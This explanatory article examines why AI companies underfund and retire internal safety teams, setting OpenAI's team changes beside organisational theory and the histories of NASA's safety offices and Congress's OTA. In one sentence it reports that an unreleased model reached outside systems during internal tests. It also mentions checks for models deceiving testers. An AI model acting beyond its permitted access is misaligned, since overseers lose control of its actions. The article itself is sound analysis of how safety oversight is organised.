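# Underfunding and retirement of internal AI safety teams

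## What is an internal AI safety team, and what would it mean to underfund and retire one?

In early 2026 OpenAI ended its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had set up the team in September 2024. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda (2026) in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*.

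Several AI companies have set up teams to find and reduce the harm their own systems could do, and later closed them, merged them or sent their members to other parts of the company. Google and Meta had dispersed safety and responsibility staff by 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the organisation. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for the work and a say in decisions. Some suspect that companies give these teams too few resources to succeed and then close them for failing.

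A safety function is the work of finding and reducing the harm a company's AI systems could do, whoever does it. A dedicated team is a named group that has its own head and a safety function as its main job. Embedded safety work is done by people in research or product teams who report to those teams' managers. Retirement is the end of a dedicated team, whether the company closes it, merges it or splits its duties among other teams.

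A company may well retire a safety team without calling it that. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that senior people in existing teams now hold the biological and cyber work. Whether this is a retirement depends on whether a named group with its own head remains. OpenAI's statement doesn't quite settle that, because it names a head of safety but no head of preparedness.

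### Kinds of team

Alignment research is the most academic kind of safety work. Axios defines alignment as efforts to make AI programs share their users' goals. An alignment team produces papers, training methods and ways to check whether a model is deceiving its testers. Little of this work has to reach a product soon. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment Science team that publishes on its own blog.

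Dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to product testing. The team tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Its main output is a finding on whether the model has crossed some threshold, usually with advice on safeguards. OpenAI calls this work preparedness and formed a dedicated team for it under a December 2023 framework, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. Since April 2025 OpenAI has used two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards while still in development. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works on similar questions. Anthropic gives AI systems that do AI research on their own as an example of the risks its research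 teams study.

Safeguards teams deal with people who misuse a product. Anthropic staffs its own with specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the usage policy, test models for harmful outputs and enforce the policy in real time. Its investigators also trace suspicious activity, ban the accounts behind it and publish reports on the methods they find. OpenAI (2025) described its "platform safety teams" similarly, and added that they pass what they learn back to the safety teams that work on models before release. Safeguards teams probably leave the most visible record of any kind of safety team, since bans and reports are easy to count.

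Responsible AI teams, which some companies call ethics teams, look at harms such as unfair treatment of particular groups, loss of privacy and misleading output. They review products, test for fairness and document what a model can and can't do well. Much of their effect is hard to see from outside, because a successful review leads the company to change a feature or not ship it.

Policy readiness means preparing for what more capable AI may do to the world, through forecasts, briefings for governments, and advice to the company's leaders. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam describes his new job as spotting what could go wrong and giving policymakers the information to start on problems early. As part of that work, he and colleagues wrote a paper on how AI could change international security.

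A team's name is a poor guide to what kind of team it is. "Mission alignment" sounds like alignment research, and Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes Achiam as supporting the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission" that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) should benefit everyone, and Platformer also describes a team that promoted the mission. If that is the better description, the team was closer to policy readiness, and OpenAI lost little technical safety work when the team ended.

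### What a team needs

The European Union has the most explicit public list of what safety work requires. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list. Under the safety chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, each signatory's top management oversees the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. The allocation has to be appropriate to the risks, but the chapter does not specify amounts.

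Money is the least informative of the four items. Researchers who can test a frontier model are scarce, and companies often want the same people for capability research, which aims to make models more able. Computing power, or compute, is also scarce, and alignment experiments and capability tests need the same chips that train new models and serve customers. A team can have its whole payroll paid and still wait months to run an experiment, so arguments about underfunding are often about compute share, the fraction of a company's computing power that goes to a given kind of work.

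Access matters as much. A team that first sees a model on launch day can report a danger but can't prevent it. Early access can also be inadequate if evaluators test a version that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A low score may then show only that the model refuses well, and someone who later removes the refusals will get a more dangerous model than the one tested. Under an appendix to the European code, signatories are to give their evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards, where one exists, along with engineering support and enough compute for long runs and repeats. They are also to give the teams enough time, with 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of the risks the appendix covers.

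A safety team's reporting line determines whose decisions bind the team's head. The code separates owning risks from monitoring how they are managed. The heads of research or product own the risks that their models create, and another executive, who should not also run research or product, monitors how well they manage those risks. A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to comply, though it may comply in some other way. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. That fits the code's model only if an executive other than the new vice-president does the monitoring.

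Finally, dedicated safety teams mostly lack the power to delay a launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees those decisions and has authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that the computer scientist Zico Kolter leads the four-member committee. Under the framework, the preparedness team could supply the evidence for a delay, but other people decided, so The Next Web overstated the team's role when it wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold. These rules may change. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its risk management in May, but by August the company was preparing a new version,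 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Outsiders rarely see any of this directly. Instead, they see budget signals such as the team's head count, a request for compute that management refused, or a post that stays empty.

### The four claims

The underfund-and-retire pattern is a causal story, and it is true of a particular team only if four claims all hold.

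1. The need persists. The hazards that the team worked on are still there when the company ends it.
2. Resources fall short of the task.
3. Performance suffers for that reason. With adequate resources, much the same people would have done clearly better.
4. Poor performance leads to the retirement. If the team had done well, the company would have kept it.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks five people to test each new model for biological and cyber risks, but gives them only one week and little compute. They run only the quickest tests and find three of the ten serious problems in a model. Customers find the other seven. Management concludes that the team adds little and folds it into the product group, and the next model carries the same kinds of risk. All four claims hold in this case. If management had ended the team only because its head resigned, the first three claims would still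 hold, but the case would not fit the pattern.

Whether a team is underfunded depends on its task. A team can double in size and still fall further behind if the models it tests become ten times harder to test. A small team can also be large enough for its task. Seven people may be plenty to promote a company's mission but far too few to solve alignment. Comparing a team's budget with another team's, or with its own from last year, therefore gives only indirect evidence of underfunding.

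The claims about performance and about the reason for the retirement are harder still, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can rerun OpenAI's last three years with a better-equipped team. The full pattern is also less likely than any of its parts. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones above it in the list are true, should give the full pattern only about 41 per cent.

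### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is a different account of why the same team was retired. Six are common enough to list, each with the claim that would be false if that explanation fully accounted for the retirement.

| Rival explanation | What happened, if it is right | The claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The need fell | The hazard shrank, or others now deal with it | The need persists |
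| The work moved | Other teams carry it on, and management prefers it there | Poor performance led to the retirement |
| Company-wide cuts | Management shrank or simplified everything, safety included | Poor performance led to the retirement |
| Failure despite adequate means | The team had what it needed and did badly anyway | Resources fell short of the task |
| The leader left | Management chose not to replace the head | Poor performance led to the retirement |
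| Management changed its view of the problem | Executives came to think the hazard smaller, or different in kind | Poor performance led to the retirement |

Proof that a team was short of compute counts against only one of these, failure despite adequate means. The other five remain possible. A company can underfund a team and then end it for an unrelated reason. That would be bad for safety, but it would be a different failure from the one the critics describe.

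The easiest reason to check for closing a safety team is that the need for it fell, at least if the company stated a closing criterion beforehand, meaning a condition under which the safety function may end. OpenAI would have struggled to give that reason about cyber risk in the summer of 2026. eWeek reports that in August the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests.

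There is a respectable argument for moving safety work from a central team into the engineering teams. The Next Web, in an article mostly critical of OpenAI, concedes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that analysts who sit with the engineers may do better. But it also points out that no single team then has a complete view of the risks. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the embedded safety work really continues.

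Some evidence also supports the company-wide explanation. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The Next Web adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" ahead of a stock-market listing. The company had also closed its video app, Sora. But nobody on the preparedness team appears to have lost a job, so the change can't have saved much in salaries. Streamlining may explain why OpenAI reorganised, but it doesn't by itself explain why the company included a catastrophic-risk team among the things to simplify.

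Failure despite adequate resources also deserves serious consideration, since some teams are badly run or take on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. This explanation is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would need to know both what resources the team had and what a competent team could have done with them.

The remaining two explanations are hard to separate from the pattern. When a head of safety leaves just as the company merges the team, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, either event may have caused the other. If a head resigns because management refused the team's requests for compute, the resignation is part of the underfunding. A change of view raises the same difficulty. After the mission alignment team ended, Achiam began studying AI's possible effects on the world, with one named colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. By August he too had left OpenAI, according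 to The Next Web. When OpenAI ended the team, it may have decided that two people who write and convene experts would suit that subject better than a team, or it may have lost interest in the rest of the team's work. "Routine reorganisation" could describe either.

### With a plan or without one

All four claims could be true whether or not anyone intended to harm the team. In the planned version, executives want the team gone, keep it short of people or compute, and wait for a poor record that will justify closing it. In the unplanned version, a manager borrows the team's chips for a product launch and returns them a quarter late. Someone gives the next round of hiring to research, and someone else brings a release date forward, cutting a week of testing. Each of them has a defensible reason. A year later, a new vice-president sees that the team has produced few results and merges it into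 another team.

There is also a case in between, which may well be the most common. Executives don't set out to make the team fail, but they know it can't do its job with the resources it has, and they leave things as they are.

The budgets can look identical in all of these cases. Showing that a small budget was part of a plan would take messages, minutes or testimony that tie it to a wish to be rid of the team, so an accusation of sabotage needs much more evidence than one of underfunding. A company can also truthfully deny sabotage and still have underfunded the team. The remedies differ too. A fixed share of compute might be enough to protect a team from managers who keep borrowing its chips. It would do much less against executives who want the team to fail, because they could hold back staff or access to models instead. A team in that position needs someone above those executives, such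 as a board committee, who is willing to overrule them.

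## Why might an organisation starve a safety function without meaning to?

Preventive work is hard to reward because nothing happens when it succeeds. Repenning and Sterman spent a decade studying why firms give up on useful improvements, with more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, cars and semiconductors. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), they concluded that most organisations reward last-minute rescues over the training and upkeep that would have made the rescues unnecessary.

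### Upkeep loses to urgent work

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Time spent on maintenance, training and better methods raises capability, but only after a delay, which is a few months for the yield of a simple machine and can be several years for product development. Capability also declines when nobody maintains it.

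When output falls short of a target, managers can ask for more hours of production or for more work on improvement. They usually ask for hours, because those help immediately. Once people can't work any more overtime, they take the time from upkeep. At first this seems to do no harm, since a machine that misses its service still runs. Then capability drops, output misses the target again, and managers ask for still more hours. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

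In an invented example, a safety team spends 70 per cent of its hours reviewing launches and 30 per cent on upkeep, such as rewriting old tests and training new staff. This upkeep is just enough to hold the team's capability at 100, so its output is 70 per cent of 100, or 70. In a busy year, the team moves to 90 per cent reviews and 10 per cent upkeep. From the next year, its capability falls by 20 per cent a year.

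| Year | Hours on reviews | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 90% | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 90% | 64 | 57.6 |

The change raises the team's total output over the first three years to 219.6, against 210 under the old split. But a manager who compares the third year with the first sees output down by 36 per cent and concludes that the team is failing. The total falls behind the old split's only in the fourth year, so an executive who moves on after three years leaves with a good record and a successor inherits the decline.

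Restoring the old split is the right decision, but it looks like a mistake for at least a year. If the successor does it in the fourth year, output drops to about 36, whereas changing nothing would have given 46.

Much depends on the 20 per cent annual fall in capability. If capability fell by only 5 per cent a year, output would stay above 70 for five years, and most managers would call the change a success. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear out faster where products and staff change quickly. Both probably change quickly at an AI company, so it could fall into the trap sooner than a refinery would.

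### Why managers draw the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman think managers often learn the wrong lesson from putting pressure on staff. In their example, a manager wants the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week and pressures the staff to deliver it. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth and infers that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager assumes that the slacking has started again. Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts, and engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club".

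A starved activity can end up looking like a bad one. When an improvement programme doesn't deliver quickly, managers decide that the method doesn't work and drop it. Total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects, fell from the third most used business tool in 1993 to 14th in 1999. Yet the studies that Repenning and Sterman cite found that firms seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors. Well-run firms may be more likely to commit, so the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman also studied one firm's attempts to improve two of its core processes. They again attributed the outcome to the delay before improvement shows results and to whom managers blame in the meantime. They built their model from what they saw at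 that firm, so the firm isn't an independent test of it.

In one case from the 2001 paper, the chemicals company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. The money was going on breakdowns, overtime and rushed parts, and too little of it on planned maintenance. If the same can happen to a safety team, a large budget doesn't show that the team has what it needs. To judge that, someone would also have to know how much of the budget goes on emergencies.

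BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, nearly went through the full pattern of underfunding and retirement. Cost cutting in the 1980s reduced planned maintenance, breakdowns multiplied, and by the early 1990s the refinery lagged well behind others in the United States. BP began to consider selling or closing it. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer started a maintenance programme, and maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. In 1996 BP announced that it would close the site. The remaining staff kept the programme going, and the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. In 1998 another company agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million and keep it running.

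Lima is unusually good evidence that neglected upkeep caused the poor performance, because much the same plant did far better once people looked after it. But it is one of two successes that Repenning and Sterman chose to illustrate their argument. Plants where the same programme failed would have been better evidence of how often neglect is the cause.

### Effort goes where someone can measure it

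A safety function can lose funding even when managers read their figures correctly, because some work produces no figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their running example, a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' scores on basic skills tests spends more time on those skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures.

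In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only task 1. The best rate of reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The C terms describe how the employee's cost of effort changes, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on task 2 that the employee gives up for each extra unit on task 1. The numerator is therefore the gain from the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. The denominator lowers the reward further when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (r).

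Suppose an extra hour of work on launches is worth 5 to a company, an extra hour of looking for hazards is worth 4, and each hour added to launches is taken from the search for hazards. The net gain from moving an hour to launches is then 1. If the company sets the launch bonus as if the gain were 5, it pays its staff to neglect hazards, even if everyone involved cares about safety as much as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worthless without it, the best contract has no bonus at all.

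Holmström and Milgrom (1991) find that when an employer can divide work between two people, one should get the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the tasks that are easiest. The employer can then reward the second person strongly without drawing effort away from the first person's work. This is a serious argument for a dedicated safety team, and against relying on product engineers to do safety work when their bonuses depend on launches.

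However, Holmstrom and Milgrom describe what a sensible employer would do, and a company that followed their advice wouldn't have the problem. They also don't model the executive who divides computing power between the two groups. If the company judges that executive mainly by launches, the same distortion would presumably affect the executive's decisions, and having a separate team would not prevent it. Their best supporting evidence is that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but selling electronics is very different from safety research.

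The distortion can also arise inside a safety function. A team whose head has to justify its budget every quarter will be tempted to spend more time banning accounts, because it can count the bans, and less time developing methods that might make a future model more honest.

### Many small economies

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has one employer who designs the jobs. In a large organisation the relevant decisions are scattered, and the people who make them may never meet. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at a Danish national laboratory into industrial accidents. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Management pushes people away from economic failure, and their own preference for less effort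 pushes them away from overload. People vary how they work from day to day, and these two steady pressures turn the small variations into a drift towards the third boundary.

Backup protections hide the drift, because a hazardous plant usually has several defences and nothing visible happens when one lapses. How far each person can safely go then depends on whether other people's defences still hold, which they generally can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each saved time or money within their own area, and together these savings made it possible for a single ordinary slip to capsize the ship.

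Small, unplanned cuts to safety work could hide one another's effects. A product manager might shorten testing because the filters will catch misuse, while the filter team loses two engineers because the tests come first. Each decision is reasonable if the other defence is sound. The psychologist James Reason argued that long spells without accidents encourage such cuts, because managers come to see protection as a cost with no return.

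The weak point in Rasmussen's evidence is that it comes from disasters. He cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and we would expect investigators to find some cost-cutting in the years before any of these. He doesn't include firms that made similar cuts and had no accident. His cases therefore show how drift can lead to an accident, but they are much weaker evidence of how often drift happens or how often it matters.

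He also only partly supports the case for dedicated teams. He argued that where regulators set safety goals and leave the method to companies, safety becomes part of ordinary operating decisions and the separate safety organisation merges with line management. Companies that have moved safety work into product teams could cite him, if they also accept his condition that the people deciding can see how close they are to the boundary.

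### Teams that exist partly to be seen

All of this assumes that the organisation wants the safety work done. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that some units exist because laws, professions and public opinion create an expectation that a proper organisation will have them, and an organisation without them looks negligent. Safety departments are one of their examples. Having one brings legitimacy, which helps an organisation get money and support, whether or not the department measurably contributes anything.

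When keeping up appearances conflicts with daily work, an organisation often "decouples" the two, keeping the organisation chart that outsiders expect while people work however they find practical. It also avoids evaluating the unit closely, since an evaluation might expose the gap. A company could therefore announce a safety team, staff it with sincere and able people, and never arrange for its findings to reach anyone who decides on launches. The team would be short of resources because management already got most of what it needed from having the team exist.

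Meyer and Rowan think the people involved mostly act in good faith rather than fraudulently, and that their commitment may even be the best way to get the work done. Their main cases are schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge, and they mostly offer propositions rather than test them. A software company has clearer measures of success, but its safety research looks more like a school in this respect.

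### Starving a team on purpose

An executive who wanted a team gone could deliberately produce the same declining record. Repenning and Sterman explicitly don't blame bad intentions, and say the trap catches talented and dedicated managers. But they studied firms that had chosen to try improvement programmes, where sabotage was unlikely.

Motives are easier to study in government, because people who want to end a public programme often have to argue for it openly. Eugene Bardach, a political scientist, wrote in the 1970s about how public policies end. He distinguished opponents, who think a policy is bad, from economisers, who want its money, and reformers, who want to replace it. He also noted that a policy may end abruptly or through a slow loss of resources. Only the opponents resemble executives who set out to weaken a safety team. An economiser can cut a programme's funding without any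 view on whether it works, so even a deliberate cut doesn't show that someone opposed the programme.

Meyer and Rowan describe a different tactic, choosing whom to evaluate. They claim that the US federal government promoted evaluations of social services partly to undercut the state, local and private bodies that ran them, and usually did not evaluate programmes it fully controlled. They give no documents proving the motive, but an investigator could look for the same contrast inside a company. If management demands measurable results from a safety team but not from other research teams of similar age and size, that is some evidence of hostility, though weak on its own, because a new executive may simply have started the reviews with that team.

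### Could these theories be wrong about a particular team?

A sceptic can fairly object that some theory here fits every outcome, since cuts to a safety team can be explained as drift and expansion as being for show. The theories are useful only if they predict things that rival explanations don't.

| Account | What to expect if it is right | What a rival explanation would lead us to expect |
|---|---|---|
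| Capability trap | Output rises when upkeep stops, then falls months or years later | Failure despite adequate means: poor output even while upkeep continues |
| Uneven measurement | Safety work that is easy to count keeps its staff, and work that is hard to count loses them | Company-wide cuts: both lose staff at about the same rate |
| Drift | Several managers make small cuts under commercial pressure while the hazards stay the same or grow | A fall in need: the hazards shrink first, and the cuts follow |
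| Display | The team begins and ends with outside attention, and management rarely checks its results | The work moved: management checks whether the new arrangement finds as many problems |
| Deliberate starvation | Management refuses this team what it grants to similar teams, even after learning the consequences | Company-wide cuts: similar teams get similar refusals |

No single row is enough to decide a case. Teams that ban accounts, for instance, might keep their staff because misuse is growing rather than because bans are easy to count. A safety team's output is also harder to judge than a refinery's, since a team that reports few problems may have missed them or may have had few to find. The order of events is the most helpful evidence, because it distinguishes a company that cut upkeep two years before its team's results declined from one whose team did badly from the start.

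The accounts also differ in how far they explain a team's closure. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why people neglect work that nobody measures, and Rasmussen explains why defences weaken, but neither gives a reason to close a team for poor results. Meyer and Rowan come close to ruling it out, because on their view management prefers not to know the results. Only Repenning and Sterman trace the process from neglect to poor performance to abandonment, and the managers they describe mostly abandoned methods, not teams.

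## What do longer histories outside AI show?

NASA, the US space agency, is probably the best-documented case of an organisation that cut its own safety staff. It did so before losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and again before losing Columbia in 2003. Official investigators examined the staffing after each accident.

### NASA before Challenger

Between 1970 and 1985, NASA cut its quality assurance staff by 70 per cent. The cut was 87 per cent at Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets. Senator Al Gore cited these NASA figures at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Hubble Space Telescope and the Space Shuttle Problems* (1990). NASA's total civil service workforce also shrank by roughly 30 per cent after the Moon landings, so agency-wide cuts explain some, but not most, of the loss.

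In its 1986 report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". NASA had declared the shuttle operational in late 1982, after the first test flights. Safety offices at the Marshall Space Flight Center then lost people, and headquarters reorganised its own several times, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need less checking. By the time of the accident, NASA's chief engineer, who oversaw safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

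Safety officials made some of the cuts themselves. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson Space Center in Houston, which managed the shuttle programme, proposed that Marshall and the other project offices stop reporting most flight safety problems and trends to the programme's managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system and that the old rules weren't productive once the shuttle was operational.

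NASA also had a Crew Safety Panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to look for hazards to astronauts. NASA had said in advance that the panel would work only during design, development and flight testing. This was a kind of closing criterion, but it depended on the project's stage, and the hazard could be just as large when that stage ended. The panel had effectively stopped work by 1980. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that took on neither its members nor its duties.

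The need for safety work can be measured from NASA's records of damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. In the first nine flights, engineers found one case of damage in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had some. Nobody plotted the trend, and Marshall's quality director said afterwards that it would have been obvious if anyone had put the data together.

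Marshall even expected a probable cause of the damage to reduce it. Technicians had raised the air pressure used to test the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the seals. In 1985 a senior official at headquarters approved further flights after hearing that higher pressure would reduce the damage. By then Marshall had tested four joints of one type at the higher pressure, and all four had eroded.

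Spotting such trends was the safety staff's job, so when NASA cut that staff, it also became less able to tell whether the cuts were safe. Managers who believe a need has fallen may stop collecting the evidence that would show they are wrong.

It is less certain how much the staff cuts contributed to the accident. The Rogers Commission thought an effective safety organisation might have prevented it. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that NASA's safety programmes were "grossly inadequate" but thought poor technical decisions over several years were the more fundamental problem. Managers at every level had heard about the O-rings, and nobody proposed grounding the fleet. If the committee is right, a larger safety office would mostly have told managers what they already knew. The committee also accepted that Congress had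 contributed to the pressure for an unrealistic 24 flights a year.

Even if the Rogers Commission was right, the Challenger disaster fits only part of the underfund-and-retire pattern. The hazard persisted, resources fell short and the safety offices performed badly. But NASA had shrunk those offices because the shuttle seemed to be doing well, and it gave them more people after they had visibly failed.

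### Rebuilding, and cutting again

In July 1986 NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. George Rodney, who ran the office, told the 1990 Senate hearing that the number of civil servants in safety and quality work had risen by 58 per cent in four years, from 845 to 1,333. At Marshall it had risen from 107 to 245.

The size of the increase depends on the source. *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives 1,092 civil servants for fiscal year 1986, which makes the rise to 1,333 only 22 per cent. The two sources nearly agree about support contractors in 1986, at 708 and 711, so they probably counted different groups of civil servants or counted them at different times. Outsiders who compare a safety team's head count over several years can easily mistake a difference in counting for a change in staffing.

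NASA kept funding most of its safety work through the projects being overseen and the headquarters offices above them. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that safety offices at NASA's centres got over 90 per cent of their budgets, about $124 million in all, from these sources. Safety officials at Johnson Space Center said that the space station project had given them far too little and then refused a request for more. They ran what they called a "minimal" programme with money from elsewhere.

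The auditors nevertheless found no instance in which this arrangement had made safety work less effective. NASA had defensible reasons for refusing to centralise the money. It feared that project managers would leave safety to somebody else, and it thought that safety offices should have to defend their requests against other priorities. GAO replied that senior leaders, rather than project offices, should make those trade-offs. The sum involved was about 1 per cent of NASA's research and development budget.

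NASA's cuts in the 1990s had a different stated reason. JPL's *Review Team Proposes Sweeping Management Organizational Changes at NASA* traces them to a government-wide drive to streamline agencies and to the president's budget targets. Government Executive's *The Few, the Tired* (2001) reported that NASA's civil service shrank by 26 per cent between 1993 and 1999. Because the cuts were agency-wide, they did not require a low opinion of the safety staff.

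The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that a consulting firm put the risk of another shuttle disaster at one in 76 per flight after Challenger and, thanks to safety reforms, one in 146 in 1995. A manager could have cited this improvement in favour of a smaller safety staff. But at one in 146, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 100 flights is still about 50 per cent.

In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA's own staff moved from checking the work directly to reviewing the contractor's measurements, and the agency cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. That November an outside advisory panel concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team found that the shuttle programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. The panel may have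 been right about what it could see in 1996, when the new contract was only starting. But a review so soon after a cut can establish little, because any harm can take time to appear.

Foam from the fuel tank struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had hit shuttles for 22 years and that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. The board also found chronic understaffing where it had expected a vigorous safety organisation. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one, and one official at Johnson Space Center held so many safety roles that he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

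Outside reviewers told NASA in 1986, 1990 and 2000 that its safety organisation wasn't independent enough. The board believed that the checks had eroded slowly and unintentionally, but those warnings make that hard to accept as a full account. By 2003, NASA's leaders appear to have known about the weakness and left it in place.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements. According to the list of duties published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could waive a technical standard. It would also analyse trends, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with damaged seals or repeated foam strikes would then have needed permission from someone who wasn't responsible for the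 schedule.

As evidence, the board pointed to organisations that already separated safety decisions from schedules and costs. The US Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches checked by an independent non-profit corporation failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the rockets differed in other ways too and the board had picked organisations with good records. The proposal also did not quickly fix NASA. Reviewers who oversaw the shuttle's return to flight praised much of the workforce, but said in comments published by SpaceRef that the organisational problems were still pervasive.

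### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the effects of new technology on its behalf. In 1995, its last year, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, under 1 per cent of what Congress spent on its own operations. Its budget had been fairly steady for several years, so Congress closed it without gradually defunding it first.

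Republicans had won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Supporters of closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said its studies often took well over a year and could arrive too late for the debates they were meant to inform. They also thought Congress's research service, its auditors and the National Academies could do the same work. Some Republicans thought OTA leaned towards the Democrats, and remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan.

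OTA's defenders, including Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, replied that the office cost very little, that a board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw it, and that none of the supposed substitutes did long technical studies for Congress. Both economisers and opponents, to use Bardach's terms for those who end public policies, voted to close OTA, so it is hard to say how much either motive mattered.

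Nobody had an independent measure of how much technical advice Congress needed, so the best evidence is what Congress did next. It never repealed the law that created OTA, and within about seven years it had asked its auditors to try doing technology assessments. They set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Two attempts to revive OTA itself failed. The House rejected a proposal to fund it in 2018, and a House committee approved $6 million for it the following year, but the final budget left that money out.

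Congress kept paying for substitutes, so part of the need evidently persisted. The people who said that another body could do the work were partly right, but the auditors didn't have a dedicated team for it until more than 20 years after OTA closed. A company that ends a team because others can take over the work should be able to say who will do it the following month.

### The White House pandemic directorate

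The National Security Council coordinates US security policy from the White House. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's administration created a directorate there for global health security and biodefence. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who headed the directorate, left in May 2018, during President Trump's administration. The national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the directorate with groups that worked on arms control and weapons of mass destruction.

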